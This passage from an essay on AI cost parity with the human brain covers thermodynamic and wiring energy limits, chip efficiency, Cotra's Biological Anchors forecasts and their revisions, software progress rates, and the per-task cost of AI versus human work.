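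Cannell replied that the Landauer limit for erasing one bit is the wrong standard, partly because a bit must also be reliable. Heat jostles the parts of any computer, so a bit needs an energy barrier to keep it from flipping by accident. Cannell measures this barrier in electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). At 0.02 eV, about the Landauer limit, a bit is wrong 49% of the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate is 1%, and at 1 eV errors are extremely rare. He estimates that a GPU built from single-electron transistors would make about two logic errors a month at 1 volt. A reliable bit therefore needs about 1 eV, roughly 50 times the Landauer limit.

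*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a response by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, objects that a computer could recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit, and would have to lose only the Landauer minimum. That is correct, but only a computer designed to recover energy would benefit. Cannell answered that conventional chips, like brains, lose all of this energy, and that he was discussing only machines that do. He accepted that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

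Cannell's next argument, about precision, is the best answer to Yudkowsky's point about ions. He treats a synapse as an analog multiplier, which represents a number by the amount of charge that crosses the membrane. Each ion crosses partly by chance, so a precise result needs many ions, just as a precise opinion poll needs many respondents. Cannell estimates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charge carriers and at least 6,000 eV, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Attwell and Laughlin's estimate of 400,000 sodium ions for each vesicle is within a factor of four of that. On this view, most of the ions that Yudkowsky considered wasteful are needed to overcome noise.

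By Lennie's figures, an additional synaptic event uses about 13 times Cannell's minimum energy, which supports his claim that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit. But that excludes the energy used for upkeep. If each event is assigned its share of all the energy the cortex uses, the ratio rises to about 340 at Lennie's firing rate.

The energy estimate also depends on the assumption of eight-bit precision. Cannell cites measurements of about five bits at synapses in the hippocampus, and in his model each additional bit requires about four times as many carriers. A five-bit synapse would need about a 64th as much energy as an eight-bit one. But he argues that synapses vary in precision and that the most precise ones use most of the energy.

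DaemonicSigil objected that nothing in physics requires an analog multiplier. A digital one has to erase only its two 8-bit inputs, which takes less than 0.32 eV. But no known digital design comes close to that. If each of the 3,000 transistors in an 8-bit multiplier lost 1 eV, the total would be 3,000 eV, half of Cannell's analog minimum, before counting wires. Cannell's number is therefore reasonable for conventional circuits, but DaemonicSigil is right that it isn't a thermodynamic limit.

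### The dispute over wires

Brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, so Cannell also estimated the least energy a wire can use. He divided the wire into tiles about a nanometre long and assumed that passing a bit from one tile to the next takes between 0.1 and 1 eV. Moving one bit one millimetre then takes roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). If signals travel along the brain's roughly one million kilometres of axons and dendrites at ten bits a second, they need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell thought this was within an order of magnitude of what the brain actually uses, and the same model gave about the right energy for wires on chips.

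The tile model drew the strongest objections in a contest for the best technical arguments about Cannell's essay, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces several. Byrnes argued that a wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit length determine all of its electrical behaviour, so the tiles are irrelevant. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. The wire never holds a row of separate bits that overwrite one another, so the Landauer limit does not apply to each nanometre.

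A contestant called spxtr tested the bound on a real coaxial cable. When a transmitter sends one watt into 100 metres of the cable at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts arrive and 906 milliwatts turn into heat. The received signal is strong enough to carry 160 billion bits a second. Therefore:

0.906 W / (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second × 10⁵ mm) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre

That is less than 1/150 of the lowest figure in Cannell's range. A thick coaxial cable can't fit inside a chip, but it still shows that the bound isn't fundamental.

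Cannell's model probably matches chips so well simply because of the voltage engineers choose. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Charging one millimetre of it to 1 volt takes half the capacitance times the square of the voltage, or 100 femtojoules, which equals Cannell's upper figure. At 0.1 volts it would take 1 femtojoule, a tenth of his lower figure.

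The contest's organiser had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but became much more sceptical and judged the tile model "likely invalid". The organiser still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible, including that a smaller brain would need less energy for its wiring but would be harder to cool. Cannell calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, producing the same heat and losing it only by radiation, would reach about 1,180 kelvin.

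Physicists whom Carlsmith consulted generally placed the brain far from the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel considers it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near this limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), David Wolpert says that the brain's huge energy use suggests evolution optimised it heavily for efficiency. He also told Carlsmith that he expected spikes to be very far from the theoretical limits. These views are compatible, since evolution could make neurons very efficient for cells that signal with ions and still leave them far less efficient than other machines might be.

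Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues (2020) place the brain at the Landauer limit in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*. They propose that the cortex performs more than 1.2 × 10²¹ logical operations a second. Each operation is a single proton jumping inside the voltage sensor of an ion channel, and the current through the open channel then amplifies it. At the limit, those operations would use about 3.6 watts, most of the 4.4 watts of ATP energy that they calculate for the cortex. But in their own energy budget, the cortex's power goes to pumping ions, recycling transmitters and supporting glia. A fair comparison has to include the energy used for amplification, which puts the cortex far above the limit even if the protons behave as proposed.

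### Why moving data costs so much

Arithmetic is a small part of the energy problem for chips. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, cite estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 million, or 64,000 times as much. Ho and colleagues collected lower figures for fetching, about 5,000 femtojoules per bit. At that rate, fetching the two numbers would take about 320,000 femtojoules, still 16,000 times as much as adding them.

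Distance explains most of the difference. The transistors that add two numbers sit very close together, while a large GPU's main memory is about three centimetres away. Smaller transistors have reduced the energy needed for the addition, but have done little to reduce the energy needed to move the numbers from memory, because a wire's capacitance per centimetre hardly changes as chips shrink. Ho and colleagues found that it stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022.

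A synapse stores its strength where it acts on incoming signals, so only the neuron's output has to travel. Cannell calculated that a GPU system simulating a brain-sized network would have to read about 10¹⁵ bits from memory at every step. Moving them three centimetres would use 3,000 joules, so running 100 steps a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain sends about 10,000 times fewer values over long distances because each neuron has one output but thousands of synapses.

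AI companies reduce the energy used per user by serving many users at once. Fetching one 16-bit number from memory takes about 80,000 femtojoules, while multiplying it by an input and adding the result to a running total takes about 300. If the chip uses each number for about 270 users before fetching the next, memory and arithmetic use about the same amount of energy.

The table compares the main energy figures for brains and chips.

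| Operation | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Splitting one ATP molecule | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 27 |
| 8-bit analog multiplication, Cannell's minimum | 10⁻¹⁵ | 300,000 |
| One more synaptic event | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 million |
| Adding two 32-bit numbers | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 million |
| Synaptic event, with its share of the cortex's energy | 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 110 million |
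| 16-bit operation on an H100 at full speed | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 240 million |
| Fetching one 16-bit number from memory | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 27 billion |

An H100 at full speed uses about twice as much energy per operation as the cortex uses per synaptic event, counting idle power on both sides. If cortical neurons fire 1.2 times a second instead of Lennie's 0.16, the cortex's energy is spread over more events and the ratio rises to 16. Both ratios count one synaptic event as one operation. If reproducing an event takes 100 operations, the top of Carlsmith's range for transmission, the brain's advantage is 100 times larger. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* rejects the comparison because FLOP/s describe the performance of a whole system and synaptic operations do not.

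### How much better can conventional chips get?

Ho and colleagues estimated the greatest energy efficiency that conventional chips could reach. They considered 4-bit operations, because shorter numbers need less energy and some AI programs can use them. Their estimate adds two costs:

- Switching transistors. Each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, allowing for reliability, and each operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches.
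- Charging wires. Each switch also charges a wire between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long, at 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

They ignored current that leaks through idle transistors because they calculated that it would usually add little. They then drew values at random from these ranges many times, and the results centred on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the equivalent for 16-bit numbers is a sixteenth of that, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

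If the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, conventional chips could use less energy than the brain for arithmetic. At the central estimate for chip efficiency, they would need 3.4 watts, a sixth of the brain's power. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, they would need 340 watts and never reach energy parity.

Including memory access could change the answer. Ho and colleagues based their wire lengths on the wires inside arithmetic units, which are much shorter than the path to external memory. Today, fetching one 16-bit number from external memory uses more than 20,000 times as much energy as an operation would at their limit. To get most of the benefit of reaching that limit, engineers would have to cut the energy used to move data by a similar factor, or use each fetched number many thousands of times.

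Other estimates differ on how much further computers can improve. Cannell thought that GPUs of 2021 were within a factor of 100 of their practical limits, and probably closer to ten. Carlsmith reported in 2020 that digital computers used 10⁵ to 10⁶ times the Landauer limit for each bit erased, and that engineers expected progress to level off at 10³ to 10⁵ times the limit.

GPUs had been doubling their energy efficiency about every 2.7 years when Ho and colleagues wrote. If that trend continued from the H100's release in 2022, GPUs would reach the limit in the early 2040s, because a 207-fold gain takes almost eight doublings, or about 21 years. NVIDIA's B200 achieves only a small part of that gain, since it does just over twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100 on 1.4 times the power.

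### Brain-inspired hardware

The limit Ho and colleagues calculated applies only to conventional digital chips, not to reversible computers, analog circuits or chips that compute inside their memory. Brain-inspired (neuromorphic) chips can combine analog circuits with computing in memory.

Analog circuits can do some arithmetic with very few parts. For example, joining two wires adds their currents. Carlsmith cites Sarpeshkar's estimate that an 8-bit analog multiplication takes four to eight transistors, compared with about 3,000 for a digital one. But analog circuits are noisy, and each part must hold enough charge carriers to give a precise answer, so designers can't shrink it as far as a digital transistor. The most efficient analog chips in Cannell's survey came close to his estimate for the brain only at less than four bits of precision.

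Wu and colleagues suggest copying dendrites instead. They built image-recognition networks in which each artificial neuron has several branches that process their inputs separately before combining them. For the same amount of computation, these networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones with up to four times as many neurons. The branches did not make the networks better at learning, but fewer neurons meant fewer outputs to store and move. Part of this saving is lost because each output has to reach more branches. Wu and colleagues did not build a chip, so they estimated the energy benefit from wiring lengths and memory use.

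Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine with a separate component for every synapse would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed, and 10 megawatts at a million times. At low speed it would save electricity but need an enormous number of components, most of them idle at any moment. A GPU needs far fewer because it reuses the same arithmetic circuits more than a billion times a second.

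That makes brain-like efficiency expensive. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so even a machine with one transistor for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would need as many transistors as 1,250 H100s. Chip makers would have to produce those components far more cheaply than GPUs before the electricity savings could pay for them. Cannell doesn't expect neuromorphic chips to be very viable until conventional chips have mostly stopped improving.

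## Can energy use or signalling rates measure what a mind can do?

Watts measure the power a brain uses, and counts of spikes and synapse traversals measure the signals it sends. Employers pay for what a mind can do, so the cost-parity argument depends on a connection between these measurements and ability. Its critics doubt that anyone can find one reliable enough for forecasting.

### Equal power, unequal ability

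A brain's energy use is a poor measure of what it can do. Albert Einstein's brain weighed about 1.23 kilograms, a little less than the average man's, and probably used no more power. Learning makes little difference to energy use either. A bookkeeper's brain runs on about 20 watts both before and after training, and a difficult task adds only about 5% to its glucose use. Bigger brains also don't do more of the work employers pay for. An elephant can't keep accounts, although its brain weighs about three times as much as a person's.

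Signalling rates are no better than energy use as a measure of what a mind can do. During an epileptic seizure, large groups of neurons fire much more than usual and use more energy, yet the person may lose consciousness. What a brain can do depends on which neurons fire and how learning has connected them. Similarly, an H100 chip can draw its full 700 watts whether it is running a model that drafts a contract or multiplying random numbers.

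Comparing animals with machines is harder still, because no common scale of ability covers both. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, matched AI systems with animals of roughly equal computing power and thought that a program that plays the video game StarCraft was about as impressive as a honeybee. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of her work on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked, "Impressive at what? Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?"

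These examples show that neither energy use nor signalling rate can measure intelligence. Someone who knows only that a device uses 20 watts, or handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, can't tell whether it could do a bookkeeper's job. But Moravec and Carlsmith were only estimating how much computing is enough for human abilities if the software is right. Many brains do less with the same resources, but that doesn't undermine such an estimate, because one capable bookkeeper proves that those resources can be enough. The elephant is a problem only for forecasters who expect the abilities to appear by themselves once the hardware is large enough.

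### Birds and aircraft

The amount of energy or computation a brain uses may not be the amount a machine needs to match it. Yudkowsky argued this in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) He began with a deliberately absurd forecast that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because the brain uses about 20 watts. Nobody would accept this, because neurons and chips plainly use energy in different ways. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation in different ways, and that forecasts based on FLOP/s seem more sensible only because nobody knows the details for either one.

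Alexander explained the point with cars, which have no leg muscles, and planes, which don't flap their wings. A forecaster in 1890 could not have reliably predicted when people would fly by estimating when engines would match a goose's power per kilogram. The goose showed that flight was possible on that much power, but an aeroplane gets its lift from fixed wings and its thrust from a propeller, so it might have needed far more or far less. The date also depended on when somebody would work out the right wing shape and a way to steer, which a chart of engine power would not show.

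The parity formula lacks a conversion factor, K, which is the number of operations a machine needs for each operation in the brain estimate. K multiplies H, so at Epoch AI's recent rate of 49% a year, each tenfold increase in K delays the forecast date by a little under six years.

Cotra and her colleagues tried to estimate K from other problems that both people and evolution had solved. Christiano, who advised her, compared natural and artificial devices and usually found nature ahead, often by a few orders of magnitude. From these comparisons and those with animals, Cotra assumed that an AI would need ten times as many operations as a brain. Alexander admitted that Christiano's estimates spanned five orders of magnitude and could change quickly, since solar panels had improved enormously relative to leaves within a few decades. He still thought they made the conversion "feel less mystical"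 and that a forecaster could include the uncertainty in the error bars. Overall, he said that reading Cotra's report changed his views by more than "literally zero".

Five orders of magnitude in K correspond to 29 years of falling chip prices. A distribution that wide still excludes some dates, so Yudkowsky is wrong if he means that it contains no information, but it is too wide to support a forecast for a particular decade.

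A more damaging objection came later, in a 2026 comment by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. He quoted a passage in which Cotra put machines about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included solar panels and dialysis machines, which are less efficient than kidneys. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the AI software of 2020 and would have produced much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But if AI software becomes only three times as efficient each year, K changes by more than nine orders of magnitude in 20 years, so a fixed estimate with a tenfold margin can't be right at both the start and the end of that period.

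In a reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as its power use rose, if machines had started to show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought computation was a better measure. This is a good answer to the charge that any comparison of resources is as silly as any other, but it relies mainly on a pattern among machines, where programs have become more capable as people gave them more computing. Nobody knows exactly where the brain fits in that pattern.

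Yudkowsky thought the brain's operation count overestimates what a mind needs, because someone who really understood minds could build one that uses fewer operations. A neuron rarely fires more than about 200 times a second, so a brain has to work with very many slow steps in parallel, while a chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible. His claim seems plausible as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't help with dates, because it leaves open when anyone will understand minds that well.

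### From running a mind to training one

Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, suggests an explanation for why Moravec's hardware arrived without human-level AI. Moravec had priced a machine that could run a mind. Before a company can run an AI model it has to train it, and training takes vastly more computing. Cotra used the brain only to work out how large the model should be, and then looked for the year in which somebody could afford to train it:

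1. The brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Multiplying by ten for less efficient software gives a model that runs at 10¹⁶.
2. Each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that training sets, accounts for about ten of those operations. The model therefore has 10¹⁵ parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.
3. Records of earlier training runs show how the computing required grows with the size of the model.
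4. Better algorithms reduce that requirement every year, while chips get cheaper and companies' budgets grow. The forecast date is the year when the cost falls within the budget.

The third step also depends on what Cotra called the horizon, the time before a model gets feedback on how well it did. This is a second for playing a slot machine and might be ten years for starting a company. Since nobody knew the right horizon, she used three, and added three estimates based on other biological quantities. The weights are the ones Alexander reports.

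| Basis of the estimate | FLOPs to train with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized model, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized model, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| All the computation in a human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All the computation in the evolution of animals | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| A model with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

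The childhood figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s multiplied by about a billion seconds. Training the middle brain-sized model takes as much arithmetic as running the finished model for three billion years. At the 2020 price of about 10¹⁷ FLOPs per dollar, the training would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, many times more money than exists.

Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave it a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. The 2052 date was 32 years away when she made the forecast, which made Yudkowsky suspicious because of Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always expect strong AI in about thirty years.

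Alexander also changed several of her assumptions together, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This made the forecast look less sensitive to its assumptions than it was, because the changes partly cancelled out. He had slowed the growth of budgets and the fall in chip prices, which delays the date, but had also sped up the improvement of algorithms, which brings it forward.

### What happened to the 2052 date

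Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research, and got 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared both forecasts with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses his comparison to explain the error.

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOPs to train, ten orders of magnitude less than the middle estimate of 10³³. Effective compute would take 18 years to grow that much at the expected rate, but less than ten at the actual rate. Cotra's median was later still, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030.

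Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson assumed a gain of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data showed 200%, or a threefold improvement each year. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed for a fixed result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She reduced that rate because she expected slower progress on harder tasks. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks, because researchers have already made most of the easy improvements on easy ones. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least.

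The next table shows how much the cost depends on that rate. It starts with the 10³³ FLOPs that the middle model needed in 2020 and reduces that figure for six years of software improvement at different rates. The costs assume H100s rented at the median price for November 2026 and running at their theoretical peak.

| Yearly gain in efficiency since 2020 | FLOPs needed in 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
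| None | 10³³ | $1.1 quadrillion |
| 1.3-fold | 2 × 10³² | $230 trillion |
| Threefold | 1.4 × 10³⁰ | $1.5 trillion |
| Sixfold | 2 × 10²⁸ | $23 billion |

If only chips get cheaper, the model remains far too expensive. With the fastest software improvement, it costs less than the $100 billion that Alexander took from Cotra's spending trend for 2040. This result depends on efficiency gains measured on existing models also applying to one that nobody has built, which is far from certain.

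Later evidence has also narrowed the range of horizons. According to Alexander, tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, showed that AI systems could already do most tasks that take a person seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. He concluded that the shortest horizon was too short, but he also doubted that AGI would need a horizon of years, since most projects can be split into smaller pieces. He argues that the report's strangest estimates hardly affected its forecast, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and that a forecast based only on a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date.

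*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that averaging guesses doesn't help if the method of making them is unsound. It accepts that rough estimates can work well when each guess is only slightly off. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two usually produce an answer within about a factor of five, because the errors partly cancel. But more than 90% of the computation in the evolution estimate took place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how people evolved. A sensible average that depends on balancing absurd extremes gives little reason to trust the estimates in between.

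That criticism is fair to the evolution estimate but too harsh on the rest. Correcting a single growth rate brought the model's date forward by more than a decade, to a year that many forecasters now find plausible. That would be surprising if everything else in the model were nonsense, though luck may have played a part. The correction also came from measuring machines, not from new knowledge about the brain.

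Cotra now expects AI to advance faster still. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation, which found that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators thought AI's contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra did not publish a new median date, but wrote that the finding naively implies much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. If the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. The public can't check much of the case, because the published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative.

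### Does hardware set the pace?

The parity formula includes a growth rate for hardware but none for software. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, defended something close to this omission in a comment reproduced by Astral Codex Ten. He argued that over the history of AI, computing had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. He also argued that researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough computing to try them, so much of what looks like progress in software follows from progress in hardware.

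Chess provides some evidence. Christiano compared the program that won the 1995 computer world championship with later software and hardware. With modern software, a team could have won while spending about 50 times less on computing, and with modern hardware, more than 1,000 times less. But he added that better software matters more than better hardware if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not play that well on any practical amount of hardware.

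This limits how far anyone can treat better software as a multiplier on computing. Yudkowsky argued that if the computing needed for a task halved every two or three years, 2006 software should have been able to play professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, the first program to beat top players. He thought that was plainly false. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that extra computing improves each method only within a certain range, and that new methods matter mostly because their range extends further. That would explain both the chess results and Yudkowsky's example. It would also mean that more hardware can bring no progress for years while researchers are stuck with a method that has reached the end of its range.

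By 2025 researchers had measured software progress on a wider set of tasks. AI systems soon reach the top score on most benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare models from different years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this with a statistical method that uses models tested on several of the same benchmarks to place all models and benchmarks on a single scale. Combining that scale with the computing used to train each model separates the effect of better software from that of larger training runs. Epoch AI's summary of the paper reports that the training computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

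Other estimates vary widely. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests about 4.5-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold a year by following the models that matched an existing level of capability with the least computing. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that this result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods, which makes later models look remarkably efficient by comparison.

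To include software in the parity formula, let S be the factor by which it reduces the required computing each year. After T years, hardware has improved by Rᵀ and the requirement has fallen by Sᵀ, so the waiting time becomes

T = log(H/C) / (log(R) + log(S))

The table applies this to hardware that is currently 100 times too expensive, with chips improving 49% a year.

| Yearly software gain | Years until parity | Delay if the brain estimate is ten times too low |
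|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 5.8 years |
| 2.4-fold | 3.6 | 1.8 years |
| Threefold | 3.1 | 1.5 years |
| Sixfold | 2.1 | 1.1 years |

With sixfold software progress, an eleven-and-a-half-year forecast based only on hardware prices is off by more than nine years. Fast software progress also makes the brain estimate matter less. As the right-hand column shows, a tenfold error in that estimate shifts the date by about one year instead of nearly six. Measuring software progress would therefore improve the forecast more than counting synapses.

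The sixfold figure describes the computing needed to train a model, while the formula describes the computing needed to run one. Training takes computing roughly in proportion to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data. If better software reduces both equally, a sixfold saving in training cuts the computing needed to run the model by a factor of about 2.4, as in the second row of the table. Even that shortens the wait by almost eight years. Software can also increase the computing used to run a model, because recent models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers can improve a model's ability by using more computing on each question, so the FLOP/s needed to match a person depends on how long the model is allowed to think.

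Jared Kaplan, who had defended Carlsmith's physical bound and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's internal measurements of its models since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs in one training run.

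Some of his evidence comes from language models, which first learn to predict text and are then trained further. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet were equally good at prediction, but further training raised their scores on the company's capability index from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 12 points lower. So even among machines of the same kind, a single number taken from the first stage of training is a poor guide to what the finished system can do.

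A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that Kaplan's statement about computing covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more computing. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and the later stages of training.

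The figures that Crox took from Epoch AI help reconcile this with Shulman's view. Computing per training run grew 3.6-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, so computing contributed slightly more than half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. With the sixfold estimate for software, computing's share falls to about two-fifths. But most of the growth in computing came from companies spending more money and training for longer. Cheaper chips, the only part of this growth that the original parity formula includes, account for about a sixth of the combined growth on the threefold estimate and an eighth on the sixfold one.

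Hardware also affects how quickly researchers find better software. Cotra uses a simple model in which experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, so making the labour nine times as productive only triples the rate at which researchers improve algorithms, unless they also get more computing for their experiments. Some improvements also bring much benefit only on large machines. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique saves roughly 10% of the computing in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

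Because software also improves, hardware prices alone can't be used to predict when machine workers will become cheap. Software progress has much less effect on predictions of when a brain could be copied at a fixed level of detail. An emulator that tracks the chemical concentrations in every stretch of every neuron must do most of that arithmetic however good AI software becomes.

### Bounds instead of dates

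Karnofsky conceded most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful. He defended the weaker claim in the title of his reply, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Shulman's argument, explained how such a bound could work. If evolution produced the best possible algorithm, machines will match the brain when they have as much computing power, and they will match it sooner if evolution produced a worse one.

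That gives a latest date only if researchers find good algorithms soon after the hardware for them exists. Relying on this is risky, because the hardware in Moravec's estimate became affordable years before any suitable software existed. Extending the date far into the future also requires assuming that computing will keep getting cheaper. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model mostly restated this assumption, since with enough growth even repeating the whole of evolution becomes affordable.

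A bound on running costs is a safer claim because it doesn't require a date. Suppose the first AI able to replace a bookkeeper requires 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which would cost about $39,000 an hour at November's rental price. The brain gives us a reason to think such an AI could still become economical. If Carlsmith's upper figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough for human abilities, better software could bring the cost down to about $390 an hour, and if his central figure is right, to about $4. The comparison doesn't show how to write that software or how long it would take, but it is some evidence that trying to develop it is worth the money.

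## What does AI cost today for work that people are paid to do?

A more direct test of cost parity is to give an AI system a task that employers already pay people to do, then compare the price of the AI's work with the price of the human's. This requires no estimate of synapses, spikes or FLOP/s. Moravec could not make the comparison in 1998 because no machine could do much of the work, but in 2026 it is possible for a growing range of tasks.

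### Paying for failures and for checking

A price for AI work usually covers a single attempt, which may fail, and somebody has to find out whether it did. Let c be the price of an attempt, v the cost of checking the result, p the chance that the result is good enough, and H the price a person charges for the same job. A client who tries the AI first, and hires a person whenever it fails, pays on average

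c + v + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H only when

c + v < p × H

Suppose a person charges $300 for a task, an AI attempt costs $5, and checking the result takes $20 of someone's time. The AI saves money if it succeeds more than one time in twelve. At lower success rates it loses money, even though an attempt costs a sixtieth of what the person charges. This calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure and that delays cost nothing, so it overstates the AI's value where mistakes are dangerous or hard to spot.

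Checking an AI's work can cost far more than the work itself. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* compares people and AI models at annotating home videos of children. A person takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs $5 to $10 per video, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the models at 89.6%, costs 11 cents, which makes it 44 to 88 times cheaper. But checking its annotations would mean having a person watch the video, which would use up most of the saving. The low price mainly helps clinics that can accept the model's error rate.

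### Physics for two dollars a problem

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. Each problem has an answer that is easy to verify but hard to guess. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer. The agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools, could search the web and write programs but got no hints.

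OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. The table divides each agent's total bill by the number of attempts and, in the last column, by the number of correct answers, which includes the cost of failures.

| Agent | Solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 | $2.79 |
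| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $0.75 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3, at standard prices | 21 | $6.23 | $14.84 |

At $100 an hour, an expert's eight-hour day costs $800, almost 340 times as much as a correct answer from GPT-6 Astra. Before checking, a correct answer from DeepSeek's model costs even less, but a physicist who uses it doesn't know which half of its answers are right. If checking each answer takes an hour of an expert's time, a correct answer costs $187 from DeepSeek and $104 from GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is then cheaper because it is more accurate, and nearly all of its cost is the expert's time.

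Human work needs checking too. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

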